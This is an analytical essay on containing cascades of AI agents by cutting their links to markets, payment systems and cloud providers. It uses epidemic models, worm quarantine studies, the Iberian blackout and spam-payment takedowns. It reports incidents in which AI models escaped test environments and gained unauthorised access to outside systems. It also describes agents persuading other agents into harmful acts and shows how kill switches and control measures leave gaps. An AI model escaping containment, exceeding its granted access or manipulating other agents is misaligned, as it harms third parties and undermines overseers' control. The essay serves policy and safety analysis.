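# Can a cascade of AI agents be contained by cutting its links instead of halting every agent?

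## What would be cut, and what would keep running?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as trading, paying a bill or running code, without a person approving each step. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Suppose an agent borrows from a second agent and defaults. The second has to sell assets to pay its own debts, the sale lowers the price of the assets a third has pledged as collateral, and the third defaults too. A cascade is a chain like this, in which each failure or forced action triggers others. Banks and power grids have long had cascades, and most knowledge of how to contain them comes from systems like those.

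The direct response is to halt the agents. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can do this by ending the program. Other agents run on hardware that no company or authority can switch off, and these would go on trading and borrowing after everyone else had complied with an order to stop. If the cascade involved 10,000 agents and the operators of 9,000 halted theirs, the other 1,000 would keep running.

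There is an argument that the remainder can keep running without much worry if its interfaces are cut. The remainder can hurt other people only by exchanging money, orders, data or computing power with them. Each point of exchange is an interface, and somebody outside controls it. Cutting an interface means closing it while the agents behind it keep running.

### Agents with no outside switch

Whether an outsider can halt an agent depends mostly on where its model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests over the internet. If the developer refuses an agent's requests, the agent stops working. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on hardware they choose.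 Running it on one's own hardware is called self-hosting.

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private systems. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute speaks of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Calling a self-hosted agent "unhaltable" is still a slight exaggeration, because its operator can stop it and police can seize the computer if they find it. But nobody else can stop it remotely within minutes or hours if the operator is unwilling, asleep or unknown.

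These agents need not be weak. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Using a different index, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a slightly shorter lag. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. That figure is for a single day. It also excludes models that laboratories hold privately, so the lag behind those could be longer. The gap is wider for hacking skills, which Barry put at six to seven months in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On any of these estimates, downloadable models would match today's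 best closed models in less than a year, and a power to halt only closed models would then no longer cover all agents at that level.

Hardware requirements narrow the problem somewhat. The files for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla's set-up for running the model lists 64 or more specialised chips, though the stated minimum for one widely used program is eight very large ones. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. So the strongest self-hosted agents will mostly run in data centres, often rented ones that have a landlord. Weaker agents can run on a desktop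 computer, and they are improving too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier of a year or less earlier.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against tampering. Every country with access to such chips would also have to cooperate, and chips without the mechanism would keep running.

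### The three interfaces

Regulated markets (stock, bond and futures exchanges and the brokers who connect customers to them) give an agent buyers for what it sells and a way to hedge. The agent trades through an account in the name of a person or a firm. The broker can block that account, the exchange can suspend the broker or stop trading in a security, and a regulator can order either of them to do so.

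Payment systems give an agent money that people outside will accept. Banks, card networks and payment processors can each refuse a customer or a transfer. Many agents would presumably also use stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The large issuers can freeze tokens at a given address and decline to redeem them for dollars. Agents could still pay one another in a cryptocurrency that has no issuer to freeze it. Issuers, their banks and the exchanges that swap tokens for dollars are gateways, meaning firms that operate on both sides of an interface.

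Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and access to hosted models, and they can suspend a customer's account. Whether a suspension cuts a link or halts the agent depends on where the agent runs. An agent running on the rented machines stops, while one that runs on its owner's hardware and only rents extra capacity loses that capacity but keeps running.

Smaller versions of a cut are already on sale. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product that stops an agent partly by blocking the credentials it needs. This works inside one company's systems, where the company issued the credentials, but across an economy thousands of separate firms issue them.

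That difficulty is a main concern of *Virtual Agent Economies*, a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). They picture a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and define its permeability as the extent to which developments inside and outside it can influence each other. They write that a fully sealed one "would be useless", because the agents' work has value only if it reaches the human economy. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless there is a deliberate change of course. No single actor controls how permeable it is. A bank that turns agents away may lose the business to one that lets them in, so reducing permeability requires many firms to act together. Among other measures, they suggest a separate currency for agents, which would concentrate traffic at the places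 where people exchange it for ordinary money and let regulators put controls there.

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said consumers were using agents mainly for recommendations, with a human still making the purchase. She expected both to change, possibly quickly in trading.

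### The argument for cutting

People who discuss containment often conflate two aims, protecting everybody outside the cascade and stopping the cascade among the agents inside it. The distinction hardly matters with a halt, since agents that have stopped running cannot default on one another or on anybody else. It matters a great deal with a cut, because a bank that refuses all transfers from a group of agents may keep its own customers safe while the agents go on bankrupting each other. A cut with that result has still done what its defenders promised. But a cut has not succeeded if losses have already reached the bank, even if the cascade ends on its own within an hour.

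The argument for cutting claims the first aim, protection of the outside, and it rests on five premises:

1. Harm reaches the outside only through interfaces.
2. The interfaces are few, and the people who would have to close them know where they are.
3. Those people can close them faster than losses cross.
4. Closing them costs less than it saves.
5. What happens inside afterwards is tolerable.

All five have to hold, and they are different sorts of claim. That harm travels only through interfaces is a claim about how economies work. It is stronger than it looks, because agents may drive down the price of an asset whose owner has never dealt with one. Whether the interfaces are known depends on record-keeping, and a self-hosted agent that trades through its owner's brokerage account looks a lot like its owner. Whether they can be closed fast enough depends partly on engineering, and the people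 closing them can use delays and rate limits to gain time before shutting anything completely.

Cutting the interfaces is worthwhile only if it saves the outside more money than it costs. If the outside would lose $10 billion with the interfaces open and $2 billion after a cut, then the blocked wages, failed trades and idle businesses caused by the cut must cost it less than $8 billion. A regulator would have to estimate these losses during the cascade, probably with poor data.

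The premise about what is tolerable gets the least attention, maybe because "inside" suggests a place with only machines in it. But people own the agents and the money the agents manage. Someone whose savings sit in a fund run by a self-hosted agent is inside too, and a cut would leave that person stuck with the losses. Most governments would probably accept this if it affected only a few speculators. They would not if it affected a tenth of a country's pensions, and the same cut would then fail on this premise without any change in the technology. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that the sandbox's permeability depends on how much of all economic activity comes to run through it.

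### What officials and researchers have proposed

Most current proposals would halt agents or slow everyone down, and only some of them amount to a cut. The most detailed design is in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second Google DeepMind paper. It proposes circuit breakers for agent markets, which would act automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold, for instance when the number of transactions between agents suddenly jumps. The lowest tier of response raises transaction costs or limits the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets. The highest tier pauses all non-essential agent activity until someone has worked out what went wrong. Authorised overseers would also have to be able to stop any agent safely, and the system would keep track of the tasks an agent had handed to others, since those helpers could keep working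 after the agent stopped.

The design does not cover an agent on a private machine whose owner ignores all this. The paper's response is to bar agents from the market unless they have a cryptographic identity tied to their owner's verified legal identity. In effect, this cuts off in advance any agent that nobody can hold to account. But safety checks take computing power and time, and the paper notes in another context that agents that skip them may outcompete those that comply. This gives owners a reason to trade in a market without the identity requirement. The paper also acknowledges what it calls the leakage problem. The market is valuable because it affects the real world, but each channel through which it does so could also carry a cascade.

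Breeden was more tentative. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations of AI agents in financial markets. She said this work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stopping trading would shut out everybody, including pension funds and human traders. It has the advantage of not requiring a list of which accounts belong to agents, but it is blunter and more expensive than cutting off only the remaining agents.

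In the United States, the pressure for legislation came from actual incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). These are the closest real cases to a cascade among self-hosted agents that nobody could halt, but they differ substantially from one. The developers were running the agents themselves, and the harm was intrusion, not a chain of financial failures. Lawmakers cite no incidents of such a cascade.

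Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The draft that Lieu's office posted would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, as well as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

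The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in a friendlier House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lieu will chair their House caucus. It is doubtful that the bill would even cover the Hugging Face breach, because a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing and the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model. A separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to discover and track agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations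 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would help locate the interfaces. Its sponsors had announced the proposal by mid-September but had not yet introduced it.

The rest depends on whom the Kill Switch Act binds. The draft before the US House of Representatives covers a company only if it offers an AI system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. A trading firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs agents for its own account does not offer the system to third parties, so the current wording would not require it to keep a switch. The developer that published the weights might have to keep one for the copy it hosts, but shutting that copy down would leave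 every downloaded copy running. The Secretary would revise the definitions each year, considering, among other things, how developers make their weights available. A revision could cover more companies, but it would not give developers a way to shut down copies on other people's machines.

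## When does removing links stop a cascade?

A law like the Kill Switch Act would leave downloaded copies running, so containing them would depend on removing links. How well this works depends on how a cascade grows, which can be described with mathematics from the study of epidemics. The main result is that cascades die out while they are still small unless they are above a threshold, where a single failure can bring down much of a network.

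### The threshold

In a network of 10,000 agents with random links between them, such as loans, each agent has c links on average. When an agent fails, it brings down each agent it is linked to with probability q. The branching ratio, b, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes, so b = cq. If agents have ten links each and a failure spreads across one link in five, b is 2. One failure leads to two, then four, then eight, until few agents are left to fail.

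When b is below 1, each round of failures is smaller on average than the one before. The expected total from one failure is 1 + b + b² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − b). For b = 0.8 that is 5 failures, and it would still be 5 if the network had ten million agents. When b is above 1, a cascade may fizzle out early by luck. Otherwise it reaches a share S of the network, where S solves

S = 1 − e^(−bS).

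An agent survives only if no failure spreads to it. Once a share S of agents has failed, the average agent has bS links along which a failure would have spread to it. With random links, the chance that an agent has no such link is e^(−bS), which must equal the surviving share, 1 − S. For b = 2, S is about 0.80. The chance that a cascade starting from one random failure grows large is also S, so at b = 2 about one in five cascades dies out by itself.

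Removing links at random lowers c, and b falls in proportion. If a regulator removes 40% of the links in a network with b = 2, b drops to 1.2 and a large cascade reaches about 31% of agents instead of 80%. Large cascades end once the share of links removed exceeds 1 − 1/b, which is half in this network.

| Branching ratio | Share a large cascade reaches | Links to remove at random |
|---|---|---|
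| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 42% | 23% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% |

In a dense network, removing links has little effect on a large cascade until many of them are gone. Removing half the links when b = 5 lowers b to 2.5, but a large cascade still reaches 89% of agents. A regulator who stopped there might wrongly conclude that cutting links doesn't work.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this threshold to AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and the views in it are their own. In their simulations of 4,000 agents, the share that failed above the threshold differed from the formula's prediction by 0.005 on average. This confirms their algebra but doesn't show that the formula describes real agents, because they chose the parameters for illustration.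 They call estimating such parameters from real deployments an open problem. Researchers have measured a branching ratio for the market crash of October 2025, but not for a network of self-hosted agents.

### What gets through a leaky cut

The remainder and everyone outside it form two populations with an interface between them. Defenders of cutting links promise to protect the outside population, so the branching ratio that matters most is the number of further outside failures that each outside failure causes. This ratio would be the same even if the agents inside had a branching ratio of 3.

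Suppose b = 0.8 outside the interface. Each failure that crosses then leads to five failures on average, counting itself. If 1,000 failures would cross an open interface, about 5,000 occur outside. A cut with a 1% leak lets ten cross, which lead to about 50. The damage is proportional to the leak, so even a cut that leaks much more than this is worth making.

The cut stops 990 of 1,000 crossings, leaving ten. With b = 1.3, each of the ten has a 0.42 probability of starting a large cascade, which would reach 42% of the outside. The probability that all ten die out is 0.58^10, or about 0.004. The cut therefore barely reduces the probability of a large cascade, which stays above 0.99. Lowering it to 0.1 would require stopping about 99.975% of crossings.

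Near the threshold of b = 1, making a cut leak less reduces the final spread less than proportionally. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far exposure spreads when a small share g of agents starts out exposed. Well below b = 1, the final share is about g/(1 − b). At exactly b = 1, it is roughly the square root of 2g, so halving g reduces the final share by less than a third. In that case, if a leak reaches 1% of the agents outside the cut, about 14% end up affected, and if it reaches 0.5%, about 10% do.

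The same 99% cut can be excellent or nearly useless, depending on q, which the people making the cut don't control at the interface. They may be able to lower it elsewhere. For instance, banks that hold more capital can absorb a default without defaulting themselves, which reduces q for everybody they owe money to.

### How much time a cut buys

A cut that lets some failures through delays a large cascade outside even when it cannot prevent one. If the number of failures inside doubles at a steady pace, so does the number that cross the cut. If the cut blocks 99% of crossings, they return to their old level once the cascade inside has grown a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Blocking 90% gives a delay of about 3.3 doublings. With the 99% cut, people have most of a week to prepare if the cascade doubles every day, but less than seven minutes if it doubles every minute.

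This calculation is too pessimistic when too few agents remain for the cascade to keep growing. If 50 of 1,000 agents have already failed, the cascade cannot grow a hundredfold, because it would run out of agents first. Crossings would then peak below their old level.

The closest real test of a leaky cut at this scale is the travel ban that China imposed on Wuhan on 23 January 2020. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) simulated its effects across more than 3,200 local populations in about 200 countries, linked by data on flights and ground travel. They estimated that each infected person initially infected 2.57 others and that infections doubled every 4.2 days. In their model, Wuhan had about 117,600 infections by the day before the ban, and the rest of mainland China had 7,500.

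Those 7,500 infections were enough to keep the epidemic going without more cases from Wuhan. In the simulation, the ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days. It helped other countries more, because about 86% of the cases they imported had come from Wuhan. Imported cases fell by 77% at first but rose again over the following weeks, mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

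Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated cuts to all travel to and from mainland China, with and without a fall in transmission from measures such as isolating the sick. These are the imported cases per day that other countries would have had by 1 March:

| Transmission in China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| A quarter lower | 26 | 5 |
| Half as high | under 10 | under 10 |

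A small cut in travel combined with a 25% reduction in disease transmission did better than a 90% cut in travel alone. For agents, this would mean cutting the interfaces while slowing the cascade behind them, perhaps by limiting how fast agents can borrow from each other. But the people who can close an interface often can't control what happens behind it, so they may not be able to do both.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a much larger effect from the Wuhan travel ban than Chinazzi and colleagues found within China. In *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, they calculated that without the ban there would have been 118% more cases over the coming week. But when infections double every 4.2 days, that difference amounts to a delay of under five days. Tian and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50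 days*, concluded that the restrictions came too late to keep the virus out of 262 cities, which it reached within 28 days. They gave more credit to measures such as closing public transport and banning gatherings. According to the review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, cities that banned travel before detecting their first case went on to have fewer cases than cities that waited, though the cities may have differed in other ways too.

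Closing one interface has less effect if another stays open. The review *Lessons from past pandemics* covers Chong and Ying Zee's model of the 2009 flu pandemic in Hong Kong. In the model, cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks, and restricting land travel from China as well increased the delay to about three and a half weeks. Neither a 90% nor a 99% restriction made the epidemic more than 10% smaller. A regulator who closed the payment systems to the remainder but left its brokerage accounts open could likewise expect less effect than from closing both.

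### Random and targeted removal

So far we have treated all links as equally important, but in most real networks a few links carry a large part of the traffic. The best evidence on how much cutting those links helps comes from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In July 2001 a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how well different cuts would have contained it. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. They judged each cut by the 95th percentile of that share, which represents a bad run.

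The simulation began with an ideal cut, in which every machine on the internet takes part. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses per second, out of 4.3 billion. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, it would find one about every 20 minutes. If all other machines refuse its traffic within 20 minutes of its infection, it infects fewer than one other on average, so the branching ratio is below 1. This closely matches the results, in which blocking infected machines one by one held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines when the reaction took less than 20 minutes, and failed completely when it took two hours.

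Filtering out the worm's code gave defenders up to two hours to respond, because one description of the worm blocks every copy. Freezing agents' accounts one at a time resembles the slower method. A bank or exchange would need a rule that recognises all the harmful transactions at once to use the faster one. Moore and colleagues warn that filtering loses its advantage against a worm that keeps changing its code, and AI agents can easily vary what they do.

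Moore and colleagues then ran simulations on a map of the real internet, which at the time consisted of 11,582 networks. They placed on it 338,652 of the machines that Code-Red had infected, and had only some of the networks filter traffic, beginning two hours after the outbreak started. When three quarters of the networks, picked at random, filtered traffic at their customers' borders, the worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected fewer than 5%. The top ten providers alone carried 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

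This supports the premise that a few well-chosen interfaces can be enough to stop a cascade. Large exchanges, stablecoin issuers and cloud companies may hold a position similar to that of large internet providers. If so, getting 40 of them to cooperate would achieve more than recruiting thousands of small firms.

The same study also shows that a fast worm can spread through the few paths that filtering leaves open. Filtering at the top 100 providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of those between individual machines. Even with a reaction time under one second, this could not keep infections below 18% after 24 hours against a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red.

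Infected machines in these simulations never stop trying to infect others, which makes the worm harder to contain than a chain of defaults, where an agent that has defaulted on all its debts has none left to default on. A hacked agent that keeps attacking others is much closer to a worm.

Attackers can also choose where a failure starts. In Nagaraj and Lee's model with b = 2, a failure at a random agent brings down 64% of the network on average, because some cascades die out early. An attacker who starts from a well-placed agent brings down 80% every time. Attackers can try to raise the branching ratio too. If it is 0.8, they can reach the threshold by making each link 25% more likely to transmit a failure. A margin below the threshold that is large enough for accidents may therefore be too small for an attack.

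### Dividing the network in advance

Segmentation means dividing a network into separate parts before a cascade starts. Nagaraj and Lee prove that with m equal, unlinked segments, a cascade that starts in one place reaches at most S/m of all agents. In their simulation with b = 2, the cascade reached 80% of agents with no division, 40% with two segments, 20% with four and 5% with sixteen.

In the proof, each segment has the same branching ratio b as the whole network had, as if agents replaced the links they lost with new ones inside their own segment. Without those replacements, dividing a random network with b = 2 into two equal halves would remove about half of all links and lower b to about 1, so the division would be more effective than the formula suggests. Which case is more realistic depends on how easily agents find new partners.

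The limit of S/m holds for a single starting point. If cascades start in two of four segments, they reach 40% of agents in total. If they start in all four, they reach 80%, the same as in an undivided network. Nagaraj and Lee take this risk seriously because AI makes it easy to scout and attack many targets at once. They argue that segments need separate login credentials, identity systems and suppliers, since an attacker who steals one password that works everywhere can start a cascade in every segment. The limit also holds for an accident that starts in one place, but not for a common shock, such as a faulty update to a model that agents in all segments use.

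A cascade can also spread through the messages agents send each other, which links between computer systems don't capture. A compromised agent can persuade another to do something harmful, and the second agent carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions, without having been hacked. Nagaraj and Lee treat these messages as a second network on top of the technical one. Its branching ratio is the number of others each agent can message multiplied by the chance that a message succeeds.

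One paper shows that the ratios for the technical network and for messages add up if a persuaded agent can spread harm through both. With a ratio of 0.8 for the technical network and 0.4 for messages, a cascade would die out on either network alone. Together the ratios sum to 1.2, and a large cascade reaches 31% of agents. With the message ratio raised to 0.8, a large cascade reaches 64%. An official who checked only the technical links would find a ratio of 0.8 and wrongly declare the network safe.

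Cutting only the technical links does not stop these messages. Nagaraj and Lee find that if the messages' branching ratio alone is above 1, dividing the technical network does not limit the cascade, however many segments there are. A payment freeze does not stop the messages either. A self-hosted agent whose bank has closed its account could still message an agent outside the freeze and persuade it to pay from a working account.

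Adding the two ratios is open to dispute. If an agent that has been persuaded can pass on only persuasion, and not a technical compromise, one ratio must exceed 1 by itself for the cascade to keep growing, so the example with 0.8 and 0.4 would die out. Nagaraj and Lee think adding them is usually right where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read.

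It is also unclear how often such messages succeed. The closest evidence cited is a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee that swapped the colours in a trading game so that red stood for good news and green for bad. About a quarter of the AI agents' decisions became plain errors, even though the stated probabilities were the same as before. So presentation can mislead these agents, but no agent in the experiment was trying to persuade another.

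Protection against persuasion mostly has to be built into the agents. An agent could check whether an instruction comes from its owner or from another agent, and refuse to give another agent's instructions the same authority as its owner's. Limiting who can message whom would also work, but it would block useful messages too.

### A cut that took seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved a fast automatic cut between power grids. Generators in southern Spain began to disconnect at 12:32:57, and 2.2 gigawatts went offline within 20 seconds, according to EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry. The voltage rose, which made more generators disconnect, which raised it further. At 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids started to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Their ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had all opened by 12:33:24,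 as Enlit reported. Protective devices automatically opened the lines to France when they detected the loss of synchronism, according to S&P Global.

TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that Spain and Portugal lost all power, while France had only brief disturbances in a small area of its south-west. Separating the Spanish and Portuguese grid from France almost entirely succeeded in protecting the grid outside, but it did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was complete by 12:33:29, about five seconds after the separation.

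The separation itself probably did not cause the collapse. Digital Substation, a trade publication, describes the cascade as already beyond recovery when the emergency measures started. According to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, the chair of the European grid operators' association said that even twice the interconnection capacity would not have stopped the blackout. The association's final report, by a panel of 49 members, attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators (ENTSO-E, 2026). Nobody can test how far the disturbance would have spread into France if the lines had stayed connected.

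Opening the lines was easier than cutting links between AI agents would be for a bank or regulator. There were only a few lines, the operators knew where they all were, and the device on each line could measure the danger there. An exchange has no comparable measurement for detecting when a customer's agent has become part of a cascade.

The links were soon useful again. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, called the connection with France crucial to the recovery. The company has a reason to stress this because it wants more such connections, but a grid without power does need electricity from somewhere to restart. Anyone who designs a way to cut the links between agents would also have to plan how to restore them.

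### When a link absorbs losses

In the epidemic formulas, an extra link can only make an outbreak worse, but in power grids a link can also carry excess load away from an overloaded grid. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this trade-off in a model that treats load as grains of sand falling on random points of a network. When a point holds more grains than its capacity, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too.

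They connected two such networks and varied the share of points with a link to the other one. Raising this share from 0.05% to 7.5% reduced the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network took up some of the load. Above that share, the risk rose again because each network could pass more load to the other, and the extra links let the whole system hold more load, which fed larger cascades. Their mathematical approximation also agreed well with simulations on the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 connection points and eight lines between them.

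This complicates the case for cutting links, though less than it first appears to. In the model, links between two networks reduced the large cascades that started within a network, but cascades arriving from the other network became steadily more common as links were added. If the only aim is to protect one network from cascades that start in the other, having no links is still best. However, the protected network could then no longer pass its own losses to the other, and a fully separate network had fewer small cascades but more very large ones.

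Whether removing links helps also depends on what passes along them. A worm can copy itself along every link without weakening, so a machine with twice as many links can infect twice as many others. Losses from a default, however, are divided among the lenders. If an agent fails owing $10 million, ten lenders may each survive their share of a loss that would have bankrupted a single lender. Removing nine of those lending links in advance protects nine lenders, but may bankrupt the remaining one if it holds the whole debt.

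Brummitt and colleagues compared networks whose number of links stayed the same through many cascades. Their results therefore apply to how closely agents and banks should be connected in normal times, and are little help in deciding whether to close an interface halfway through a cascade. They also found that two networks that differ in size or load cannot both have their best number of links, and that adding links to reduce large cascades within each network can lead to larger ones across the whole system.

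## Can the links be found and cut before losses cross?

The power lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically within seconds. Closing an account takes longer because somebody has to notice the cascade, work out which accounts belong to the agents in it, and persuade or order a company to close them. The cut then lasts only until the agents' owners find another company.

### What closing an interface involves

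A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Some issuers build a list of blocked addresses into the program so that they can freeze tokens, and tokens at a listed address cannot move. Adding an address usually takes seconds or minutes because it is an ordinary blockchain transaction, but finding the right address and deciding to block it can take far longer.

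In the United States, a court or a federal agency can order a stablecoin issuer to freeze its tokens. The President signed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, on 18 July 2025, according to Paul Hastings' *The GENIUS Act*. Under the Act, published as US Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, a "lawful order" can require an issuer to seize, freeze or destroy its tokens, or to prevent their transfer. Issuers must keep the technical means to freeze tokens. According to *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, this includes tokens whose holders have no relationship with the issuer and keep them in wallets that no company manages. An issuer could therefore be ordered to freeze tokens held by an AI agent that has never opened an account anywhere.

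But the order has to specify which stablecoins or accounts to block, according to the compiled text of the Act on govinfo, the US government's publications site. An agency may know that a cascade is under way but not which addresses are in it, in which case it can't specify the accounts. An issuer can act without an order if its terms of service allow it. That saves time, but the issuer still has to find the addresses, and it risks angering customers if it blocks the wrong ones.

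Issuers abroad are harder to compel. O'Donoghue, in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal*, reports that the US Treasury has proposed requiring foreign issuers that want access to the American market to be technically able to comply with American orders. An issuer that doesn't want that access would have less reason to comply.

Brokers and exchanges start with better records. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent cannot just start trading in regulated finance. Somebody has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks, and firms have to settle who is liable. The broker therefore has a named customer and a contract that usually lets it suspend trading without going to court. But it may not know whether the customer or an agent is placing the orders. Blocking new orders is quicker than closing the account,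 which requires someone to decide what to do with the investments still in it.

Gong expects agents' first experiments in finance to be in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain do the lending and trading. Software that controls an address can use these programs without an account or a broker. A regulator could still ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze the address, or ask an exchange not to convert the address's tokens into dollars, but there may be no record of whose address it is.

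A cloud company usually relies on its terms of service. If the terms prohibit what a customer is doing, the company can suspend the account on its own authority.

### How spam sellers lost their banks

Researchers have studied the closing of payment accounts most closely among shops that advertised through spam. These shops sold counterfeit medicines and software, mostly to people paying by card. A seller typically ran many websites and paid independent spammers a commission on each sale. To take cards, the seller needed an account at an acquiring bank, which collects card payments on behalf of shops.

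There seemed to be very few such banks. In 2011, a team that bought goods from these shops found that just three banks handled payments for the sites in over 95% of the spam it studied. The team suggested that closing the accounts would do more damage than taking down websites. A seller could replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks.

Members of that team could test the idea a year later, because Visa had tightened its rules and owners of counterfeited brands had started to file complaints. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 sellers of medicines and 15 of software for over two years. They attempted 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 succeeded. Card issuers told them which bank had received each payment. They found 30 banks, more than the earlier study suggested, but most of the medicine orders went through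 only 12.

To file a complaint, a brand owner bought a counterfeit product undercover and sent the evidence to the card network, which traced the payment to the acquiring bank. The network then asked the bank to deal with the shop and could fine it if it didn't. A bank that kept breaking the rules could eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the shop's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

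McCoy and colleagues checked what happened to their next order from a seller after one of its accounts had fallen out of use:

| Next order from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly caused sellers to lose their bank accounts, but most found another bank. The share that stopped taking payments was barely higher than among sellers whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Among medicine sellers, it was slightly lower, at 13% against 18%, though the 13% comes from only 32 accounts.

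For software, by contrast, 38% of accounts with complaints had no further successful orders, compared with 18% of the others. These numbers are also small, but messages from people in the trade support them. In November 2011, one seller told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every such software seller had shut.

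McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because a single large manufacturer complained about every seller and then pursued each new account. To see how much persistence matters, suppose a seller needs 14 days to find a new bank and the manufacturer needs 30 days to get each account closed. The seller cannot take card payments for 14 days out of every 44, or 32% of the time. If the manufacturer gets accounts closed in seven days, this rises to 67%, which few businesses would survive.

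Spare accounts undo much of this. One medicine seller's payments went through four banks in the second half of 2011. If each account was out of action 32% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be out together only 1% of the time. A brand owner would have to get all of such a seller's accounts closed at about the same time to keep it from taking cards.

Sellers also adapted in other ways. Several of the largest moved together from one Azerbaijani bank to another in February 2011, and some later moved to banks in Georgia, Mauritius and China. When the study began in 2010, nearly 90% of medicine sales carried the correct category code, which tells banks what a shop sells. By the study's last two months, close to 70% carried a wrong code. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the manufacturer that had complained, since only a brand's owner could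 complain about counterfeits of its products.

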